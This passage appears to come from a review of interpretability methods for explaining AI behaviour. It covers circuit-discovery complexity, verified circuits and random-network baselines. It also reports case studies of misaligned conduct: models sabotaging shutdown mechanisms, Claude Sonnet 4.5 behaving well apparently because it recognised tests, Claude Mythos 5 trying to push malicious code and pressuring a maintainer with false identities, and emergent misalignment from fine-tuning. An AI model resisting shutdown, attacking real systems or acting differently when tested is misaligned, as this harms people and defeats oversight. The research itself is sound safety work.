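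Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most people would want to accept can also count as illusions under this definition. Geiger also co-wrote the later, published version of the paper they were answering. The first adding network shows how this can happen. Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (2, 3, 1) as the source, so that both totals are 6. The direction of h₁ is an equal mixture of (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. For these inputs, the first direction is dormant because h₁ + h₂ is 6 in both runs, and the second is disconnected because the output depends only on h₁ + h₂. Yet the network stores a + b in h₁, and swapping in the source's value of h₁ gives 5 + 3 = 8, as the algorithm requires.

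One pair of inputs is therefore not enough to distinguish the two examples under this definition. Replacing the whole layer's values with those from many different sources does distinguish them, because it changes the adding network's output whenever the totals differ and never changes the output of the network with the idle units. A successful swap along a learned direction is weak evidence by itself, but a direction that contains a disconnected part is not necessarily an illusion.

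### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even when a question has one right answer, finding it may take too long. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analysed a range of questions about multi-layer perceptrons, networks of ordinary units like the MLPs inside transformers. The table gives some of their results for a known input or set of inputs. "Intractable" means that, unless P = NP, no method can answer the question for every network in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

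| Question | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Can k units or fewer reproduce the output by themselves? | Intractable |
| Can removing k units or fewer change the output? | Intractable |
| Can patching k units or fewer produce a chosen output? | Intractable |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one unit that it can't lose? | Tractable |
| Which units respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Tractable |
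| Does the output survive the loss of any k units from a given group? | Tractable if the group is small |

The first three are close to what people mean by finding a few main causes. They remain hard even when the network is shallow or the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest. Finding a circuit that works on every possible input is harder still.

The fourth question is easy because the circuit has to meet a much weaker condition. If the network's parts are added one at a time, in any order, the circuit fails when empty and works when complete, so at some point adding a part must turn a failing circuit into a working one. A program can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about nine tests for 300 parts instead of 2³⁰⁰. The working circuit fails without the part added at that point, but all its other parts may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest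 that automated searches such as ACDC often find circuits of this weaker kind, which would help explain why the circuits look reasonable yet contain unnecessary parts.

P versus NP remains open, although most computer scientists expect the two to differ. The results don't assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. However, the claims about shallow networks also assume that two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], are different, which the hypothesis would have implied. The refutation removes that reason for believing the assumption but doesn't show that it is false.

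These results concern the worst case. The proofs translate known hard problems into networks, and training may never produce networks like those. Many of the questions can also be translated into a standard logic problem that programs often solve well in practice, despite its worst-case difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues concede that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easy, but think the evidence so far is against this, because existing methods often return unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, since poor methods or badly chosen replacement values could cause the same failures.

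### Guarantees for small networks

Hadad and colleagues accept longer computing times in exchange for certainty. Their method joins a network and a copy of the candidate circuit into one larger network with shared inputs. A verification program tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance, for any input in a continuous region around the test examples. The search removes parts one at a time and keeps each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

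They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs, on image classifiers for four datasets. The parts were neurons in the classifier for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters in the others.

| Dataset | Average parts in circuit (sampled, proved) | Average time in seconds (sampled, proved) | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5, 19.2 | 0.23, 2,971 | 46.5% |
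| MNIST | 12.6, 15.8 | 0.31, 612 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB | 28.9, 29.6 | 0.11, 991 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8, 6.8 | 0.01, 180 | 9.5% |

The proved circuits held in every case and were only slightly larger. A second version guarantees that the circuit works for every replacement value within a range in the parts outside it. Its circuits averaged between 5 and 66 parts, and each CIFAR-10 circuit took about an hour and a half. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification programs can't yet handle leading language models, so for now the results are more useful as a standard of comparison than as a tool for investigating those models.

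They also offer a way to find the smallest circuit. If replacing a certain group of parts breaks the behaviour, every working circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The smallest set that includes a member of every such group is the smallest circuit, provided that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. In the system with two copies of X, the only minimal group whose replacement breaks the behaviour is A and B together. The method can therefore return either A or B, so a circuit proven to be faithful and as small as possible may not be the only one.

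### Comparing explanations with random networks

Interpretability methods can return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a similar result in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found areas of its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested so many places in the brain that some appeared to respond by chance. The paper mainly proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against alternatives.

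The simplest test runs the same method on B randomised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A low p means few random copies matched the real network's score. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies the test to probes. In every layer of BERT, a probe for whether a film review was positive did far better than guessing, but no layer's result was significant when compared with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. A probe for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a probe for the location of places already reached an R² of about 0.45 using the numbers that represent the place names before the first layer, and random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained model's later layers did clearly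 better than the random ones, so training had improved the result, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues would fail this test, since they matched random networks perfectly. But the test is weak, because a circuit can do far better than anything in a random network while another circuit in the same trained network does equally well. The paper therefore also recommends that researchers report how much their best explanation leaves unexplained and, if the evidence fits several explanations, list them all. It exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses.

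### What each way out costs

The most direct reply to the alignment theorem is to allow only linear maps. In the experiments on the largest Pythia model, linear maps approached a perfect match only after training, and their accuracy rose with the model's own, as it should in a good test. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. The test can't check that assumption, and it would miss any variable that the network encodes in another way. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may supply part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must choose the kind of map "on a case-by-case basis", but a general procedure is supposed to remove the need for a fresh judgement each time.

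Scientists in every field prefer simpler explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this preference for neural networks. It would reject a map that works as a giant lookup table. But in the system with two copies, it would have selected A or B alone, and either choice gives wrong predictions about interventions. A preference for small circuits therefore suits someone who wants a part that can perform the task, but it is risky for someone who wants to predict the effect of a repair. It also makes the search hard, as the complexity results show.

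Accepting several explanations avoids these mistakes, but it can leave an investigator with a long list. The investigator can then look for what the explanations agree on. In the system with two copies, the explanation that names only A and the one that names only B both correctly imply that removing A and B together will break the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues study sets of units that overlap every working circuit, because removing such a set is certain to have an effect. However, finding a small set of this kind is also intractable in the worst case.

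Some causal questions have a single answer even when many algorithms fit the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the effect of replacing a part is a definite quantity once a researcher has specified the replacement and the inputs. An investigator therefore does not need to decide which algorithm a model follows before testing whether it would have attacked a system if the prompt had said the system was real.

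## The case for investigating one behaviour at a time

Suppose a model attacked a system, and an investigator wants to know whether it would still have done so if the prompt had said the system was real. The investigator has to change one sentence of the prompt and count the attacks over enough runs. Advocates of case studies think researchers should approach most causal questions about networks this way. They start with one behaviour that needs explaining, list its possible causes, and look for a change that would affect the behaviour under one explanation but not another. They don't expect the same test to work on the next case, because one behaviour may come from badly worded instructions and another from a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

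There is also a practical argument. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the behaviours that now matter most for safety involve large models, complicated environments and long written reasoning, and most interpretability methods work poorly with all three. Researchers can still experiment on such a model by editing its prompt. The DeepMind team thinks that designing a good patching experiment and choosing a small prompt edit take similar skill, because both require the researcher to think about what else the change might affect.

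A test is useful to the extent that the rival explanations predict different results. For two explanations A and B,

odds of A against B after the test = odds before the test × P(result | A) / P(result | B)

If two explanations make a test's result equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result gives no reason to prefer either explanation, however many runs the test includes. Researchers have to devise a test with a ratio further from 1 for each pair of competing explanations, and this step relies on judgement more than any other part of the approach.

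### Strategies from the life sciences

Biologists have long worked without a general procedure for finding mechanisms. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe strategies they have used instead, including decomposition, which divides what a system does into simpler operations, and localisation, which assigns those operations to physical parts. Both are heuristics that often help but can fail. In 1897, for example, Eduard Buchner found that an extract of yeast could ferment sugar without any living cells, and he attributed this to a single enzyme, which he named zymase. He was wrong that only one enzyme was involved, but he had directed biochemists to the right kind of part, and they later found that fermentation needs a whole chain of enzymes.

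Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend that researchers study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. They want researchers to coordinate pattern recognition, functional decomposition, localisation and systematic experimental manipulation instead of applying one method at a time. Wang and colleagues' work on the indirect-object circuit is a fair example, because they combined decomposition with localisation and used the result of each round of patching to decide where to look next.

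### Shutdown resistance

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. The models were solving a series of maths problems and had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they were told that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often interfered with the mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

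One explanation is that the models value their own survival. Another is that their instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes how the company's interpretability team tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment. The team first read the reasoning the model wrote just after the shutdown message. Whenever the model had been warned and still did not comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its task, or at least avoid losing its progress. The team then varied the instructions and ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

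| Version of the test | Episodes with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that allowing the shutdown takes precedence | 100% |
| Same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown request only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

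In the first row, the model complied in 7% of episodes. It did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%, because the team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including attempts to submit answers early or save results. In some of the 16% of episodes where the model failed to comply after a warning, it did try to disable the shutdown script.

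The last row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive, because a model with such a drive would have as much reason to resist after finishing the problems as before. The test with the replacement model barely distinguishes a mild preference for survival from indifference, because the team raised the stakes only after clarifying the instructions, when compliance had already reached 100%. An indifferent model would comply every time in that test, and so would a model with a mild preference that gives way to any clear order, so the ratio in the formula is close to 1. If the team had raised the stakes with the ordinary warning, where compliance was 84%, a mild preference could have lowered compliance further. The team accepts that its results don't rule out a mild preference.

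The clearer instructions also changed two things at once. They said which instruction took priority, and they told the model to keep requesting problems. The second change addressed cases where the model had issued no command at all, apparently because it believed this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been attempts to comply, and part of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from the second change.

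Given the same instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 episodes. But Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reported that clearer instructions reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models without ending it, even though one version said that allowing the shutdown took priority "over literally any other instruction". The DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's wording.

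*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Moving the instruction doesn't make it less clear, so clarity can't be the only thing that affects whether the models obey it.

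Readers also disagreed about what the DeepMind experiments had explained. One commenter argued that a model with almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and that this reasoning is what people should worry about. The commenter thought the clear instructions had outweighed the reasoning but hadn't shown that it was absent. Someone replied that the model's avoidance of a shutdown that would interrupt one particular task was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency towards self-preservation acquired in training. The two sides accept the same numbers but make different comparisons. The cause is the unclear priority if the model is compared with itself under clearer instructions, but it is the reasoning if the comparison is with a model that never reasons from its task to the need to keep running.

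### Good behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model might have become better behaved, or it might have recognised the tests and behaved well to pass them. It had become much better at recognising tests.

Editing the prompt is a poor way to separate these explanations, because it is very hard to write an artificial situation that such a model will believe is real. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team changed the model's activations instead. They derived a direction for evaluation awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and steered the model away from it during the tests. Misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8% of cases, which suggests that the model's awareness of being tested contributed to its good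 behaviour.

The 8% does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Steering only partly removed the awareness, so the true figure for these situations could be higher. It could also be lower, because the direction might represent something else, such as a concept related to misconduct, and steering along it might have caused the misbehaviour. The DeepMind team doubts this happened but thinks it is important to check. Steering equally hard in random directions would show whether any disturbance of that size raises the rate. A stricter check would be to apply the original steering in situations the model already believes are real. If the direction represents only awareness of being tested, the steering should make little difference there.

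*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Anthropic method that can look for such awareness without choosing a direction in advance. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. When they used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these cases with independent methods because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions.

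### Claude's conduct in security tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, discovered that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. In the most severe case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted.

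The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and their usual cyber safeguards were off. It ran the task 122 times with several models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), so the other models' 79 runs included only one. Internet access made the actions possible, but it doesn't explain why Mythos 5 was so much more likely to take them.

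One innocent explanation, which appears in Mythos 5's own reasoning, is that it believed its targets were simulated. The rival explanation is that it was set on completing the task and would have attacked even if it had known the targets were real. If the mistaken belief was the cause, correcting it should reduce the attacks.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, tested this by replaying the situation in a simulation. UK AISI reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Its reasons for concluding that the targets were simulated were often invalid.

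A model may not believe a sentence in its prompt, so adding one gives less control than overwriting an activation. Mythos 5 could have taken the sentence for part of the exercise. When asked directly, the model often seemed to accept that real people would suffer, which partly addresses this worry. But its answers may not match the assumptions it makes in the middle of a task. The replays were also simulations, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its reasons were bad.

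Even so, the results are strong evidence against the innocent explanation, but they reveal less about what did drive the attacks. In August, Anthropic had attributed its models' conduct in security tests partly to motivated reasoning. The replays fit that description well, but it describes a pattern in the model's reasoning and doesn't identify what in the network or its training produces that pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning.

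Mistaken belief more plausibly explains the separate incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), where the prompts wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access. Anthropic still judged the conduct misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

In UK AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and more often wrote that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change. The same question arose with Sonnet 4.5, and the same experiment could help to answer it here. If suppressing the newer models' awareness brought the attacks back, and the same push had no such effect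 elsewhere, better training could not fully explain the change.

### The laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of approach in December 2025. The Sonnet 4.5 investigation is Nanda's first example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement. The team had also been disappointed by its earlier work. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features. In hindsight, the team could not say how useful a given improvement in that score was.

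The team now wants researchers to measure progress with proxy tasks, which stand in for a larger goal and have a checkable result. One example is predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. By this standard, the team found sparse autoencoders disappointing as probes but useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. It also recommends limiting open-ended exploration, ideally to about two weeks, and then looking for a task to test the results.

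Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026, prompted partly by the security incidents. Lindsey writes that the team now focuses on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and that finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour is one of its main directions.

Reading a model's written reasoning is the simplest tool for such investigations, but it may be becoming less useful. The DeepMind team got its main hypothesis about shutdown resistance by reading Gemini's reasoning. However, Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigators who start with the simplest method that works may therefore have to look inside the network more often. Lindsey's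 team also still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

### The case for understanding the whole network

Kästner and Crook think this change gives up too much. Like the advocates of case studies, they favour flexible strategies, but they want to use them to explain how a trained system works as a whole. They accept that a method tailored to one context can explain a particular output. But they doubt that any number of such explanations will show how a system would respond in untested situations, which safety requires knowing.

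Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this. An attribution map could show that the label mattered, but not why it affected the classification more than the fruit did. Researchers who studied the model systematically found neurons that responded to both pictures of a thing and its written name, which explained the error and made similar ones easy to predict. An investigator who waits for a failure before looking for its cause would find such a weakness only after it had caused harm.

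*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection, about incentives. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and the pragmatic approach compares it with less demanding methods that never look inside. The essay argues that only work that improves the score survives this comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. The Sonnet 4.5 case gives this objection some support. The DeepMind team praises it as a success achieved with very incomplete understanding, but that incomplete understanding also makes it hard to be sure that the push suppressed only the model's awareness of being tested.

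Other critics object that nobody can plan the most important discoveries by working backwards from a use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work this way. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team argues only that the field already has plenty of curiosity-driven research and that the next researcher would do more good on other work. Nanda seems to have become more pessimistic about the older ambition than this argument requires. Introducing an interview, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

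These positions are easier to combine than they appear. Goodfire's audit of neurons is part of the more ambitious programme, but an investigator could use its descriptions to form hypotheses about a particular incident. The disagreement is mainly about where to spend limited money and time, and three investigations can't settle that.

### How an investigation can go wrong

Investigators can only compare explanations that somebody has listed. The shutdown study compared two, confusion about priorities and self-preservation, but the model's reasoning suggests a third, that it may have treated the shutdown as a puzzle. Google DeepMind used Gemini to classify the reasoning that followed the shutdown message, and people checked a sample of the results. Among the episodes where the model failed to comply, 33% of those without an advance warning and 89% of those with one contained reasoning about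 whether the shutdown was part of the real challenge.

The experiments do not show whether the models resisted because they were unsure which instruction took priority or because they treated the shutdown as part of the challenge. Stating that the shutdown takes precedence would settle the priority, but it would also discourage the models from seeing the shutdown as a puzzle. Moving the shutdown to the end of the task would leave no puzzle to solve. A better test would leave the priority unclear but state that the shutdown is not part of the challenge. Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted shutdown even with DeepMind's instructions. The DeepMind team suspects that models trained for coding may be drawn to anything that looks like a coding puzzle.

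Investigators may also stop too soon. The DeepMind team stopped once a change of prompt had removed the behaviour. That was enough to decide whether this environment provides good evidence of a survival drive, which was the team's purpose, but it would not be enough to identify the main cause, because a change can remove a behaviour without acting on what caused it. A convincing explanation from the model can also tempt investigators to stop. If investigators had accepted Mythos 5's statements that its targets were simulated, they would have recorded the behaviour as an honest mistake.

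Investigators often have few cases. Nine runs out of 43 are compatible with an underlying rate between about 11% and 35%, and all of them came from one task. Reading transcripts closely does not fix this, because different readers may notice different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience study in which several research groups analysed the same data to answer the same question and got different results. Replays give investigators far more runs, but those runs are of a situation the investigators have rebuilt themselves.

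The people with the best access to a model often have a stake in the answer. Google benefits if Gemini was merely confused, and Anthropic benefits if its newer models behave better because of its training. UK AISI was investigating a failure in its own test. This doesn't show that any of them reached the wrong conclusion, and Anthropic did call Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But an investigator with a stake may think of some explanations more easily than others.

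The investigators took several precautions. The DeepMind team tried its instructions on a competitor's models and reported that Palisade's results differed from its own. UK AISI and Anthropic analysed the Mythos 5 incident separately and published their reports on the same day, so outsiders can see that the two disagree about the newer models. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems.

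That plan helped before the review began. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

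## Whether findings carry over to other behaviours and models

UK AISI and Anthropic investigated what Claude Mythos 5 did in one task, and people who work with other models will want to know how much of the explanation applies to theirs. The dispute between general procedures and case studies also depends on whether findings carry over. If causes found in one case recur in others, case studies can lead to general rules, as Semmelweis's study of one maternity division led to a rule for every hospital. Otherwise, researchers would have to investigate each behaviour separately. They could still use the same method each time, but their earlier results wouldn't reduce the work.

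A finding can carry over to new prompts for the same behaviour, to other behaviours in the same model, or to other models. A finding that carries over in one of these ways may not carry over in the other two.

### New wordings of the same task

Researchers searching for a circuit usually average over many prompts and treat the result as the model's mechanism for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether such circuits still work when the task stays the same but the prompts change. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying their wording, complexity or subject matter. In one task, entity binding, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model must name the object in a particular box. Some variants differed only in the position of that object on the list, from first to eighth.

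For each variant, they found a circuit by attribution patching with integrated gradients, kept the top 5% of connections, and tested the circuit on another variant of the same task. They counted a circuit as carrying over if it was about as faithful on the second variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise. The table pools the results for GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Task | Pairs where both circuits carry over | Pairs where only one does | Pairs where neither does |
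|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In most pairs, a circuit carries over in only one direction. This can happen when one mechanism contains the other, or when the two share some parts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the faithfulness of the circuit for questions about the first object fell from 0.93 on its own prompts to 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Tests on questions about the first object alone would not have revealed this drop.

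Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper split in GPT-2 small when it had to choose between singular and plural verbs. The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the prompt's template, and they overlapped heavily within each group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, an intervention based on another prompt's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular verbs instead. Wu and colleagues think a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in countless ways.

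Some of the variation comes from the search method, because circuits also change when researchers draw new prompts from the same template. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by changing how they score a connection. Both the old score and the new one follow the connection's activation a through K small steps from the contrasting prompt to the actual one, with gradient g at each step:

old score = (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

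new score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and does not change in the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The activation's rise adds 1 to the output. The new score is 1, but the old score is only 0.5 because it also counts the gradient from the second step, when the activation did not change.

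The effect of rewording should therefore be compared with how much circuits differ without it. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison for prompts that ask a model to rate texts. Circuits from two halves of the same dataset shared 65–80% of their connections, while circuits for different rating tasks shared 24–49%. When the researchers reworded the instruction and renamed the labels, the overlap in connections fell, in the worst case, to roughly the level found between different tasks. The overlap in the parts that those connections link stayed above 45% in every case. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, also found a common core. They compared circuits for one indirect-object sentence and its paraphrases with a circuit averaged over 1,000 sentences. Each circuit was limited to about 500 connections, and 66 connections appeared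 in all of them.

Work on the indirect-object task helps to explain why parts recur more reliably than connections. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by identifying the information that made each attention head attend to a particular word. GPT-2 small used one of its name movers, the heads that copy a name to the output, whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. When it came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the name mover responded to that mark. When the right name came first, this mark couldn't identify it, and the model relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are tentative, but the signals entering the head clearly differed. An explanation of how the head finds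 the name may therefore hold for only one order, even though the head copies the name in both.

The same pattern appeared across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same parts for the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task, often with different signals. The circuits differed more between languages with less similar syntax (a correlation of 0.83), although four languages give only six pairs to compare.

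### Other behaviours in the same model

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported that GPT-2's circuits for identifying indirect objects and for answering questions about coloured objects overlap. They chose the second task because it seemed to need a similar strategy, picking the answer from a list of candidates. Their preliminary work on tasks without this similarity, such as naming a country's capital, found virtually no overlap. This supports the rule of thumb of checking known parts first when a new task calls for a familiar operation, though researchers still have to recognise the operation.

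A circuit that works for two behaviours may be two circuits joined together. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama-3.1-8B by searching for a single circuit using an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

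Of the mixed circuit's connections, 98% also appear in at least one of the separate circuits but only 28% appear in both, so the mixed circuit is less general than it looks. A dataset that researchers regard as one task could produce the same kind of mixture without their noticing. Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts into groups by their attribution scores and then finding a circuit for each group. A computer can do the sorting without human labels, but Rai and colleagues treat the groups only as hypotheses about which prompts share a mechanism.

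### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence on whether findings transfer between models concerns misconduct that appears after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

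Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. For health advice, making a quarter of the training answers subtly wrong was enough. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad answers.

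To find the cause, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They recorded how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each one and selected the ten that most strongly produced misconduct. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and several of the others were active on sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models misbehave less. The rise in this feature's activity separated all the misaligned models they examined from all the aligned ones.

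The team's explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text. These characters are likely to give bad answers, so fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the imitation, and the model takes on the rest of their conduct too. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the misconduct questions but was more deceptive in other tests, so the finding carried over to a somewhat different behaviour. The team acknowledges that this was an easy case, since the misconduct was already known and easy to reproduce, and the fine-tuning was brief.

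A single direction largely controls refusal in many chat models, so other researchers had reason to look for an even simpler cause. In June 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models by subtracting its mean activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. Directions from models trained on different data had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Removing one model's direction from another model's activations made the second model give fewer misaligned answers. These results suggested that a cause found in one model could apply to every model with this problem.

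### What later studies confirmed and qualified

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts as well as shared directions. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they inserted the output of each of 368 attention heads into the original model and ranked the heads by how far this moved the activations towards the copy's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model.

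| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The outputs of the three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Inserting one copy's outputs into another recovered 59–119% of the effect that the second copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This is good evidence that the same few heads matter in all three copies, but it comes from only nine test prompts. The medical copy also still misbehaved more than half as often as before, so other parts must contribute too.

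All three datasets consist of advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared misalignment directions from more varied training data, using two models with 32 billion weights.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1 | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1 | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
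| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Medical advice and the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The directions are similar when the training data are conversations but differ when some of the data are code, even if the content is the same. Olmo-3.1 fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code version instead raised it to 15.28%. An engineer who relied on the 2025 result to repair this model could therefore have made it worse.

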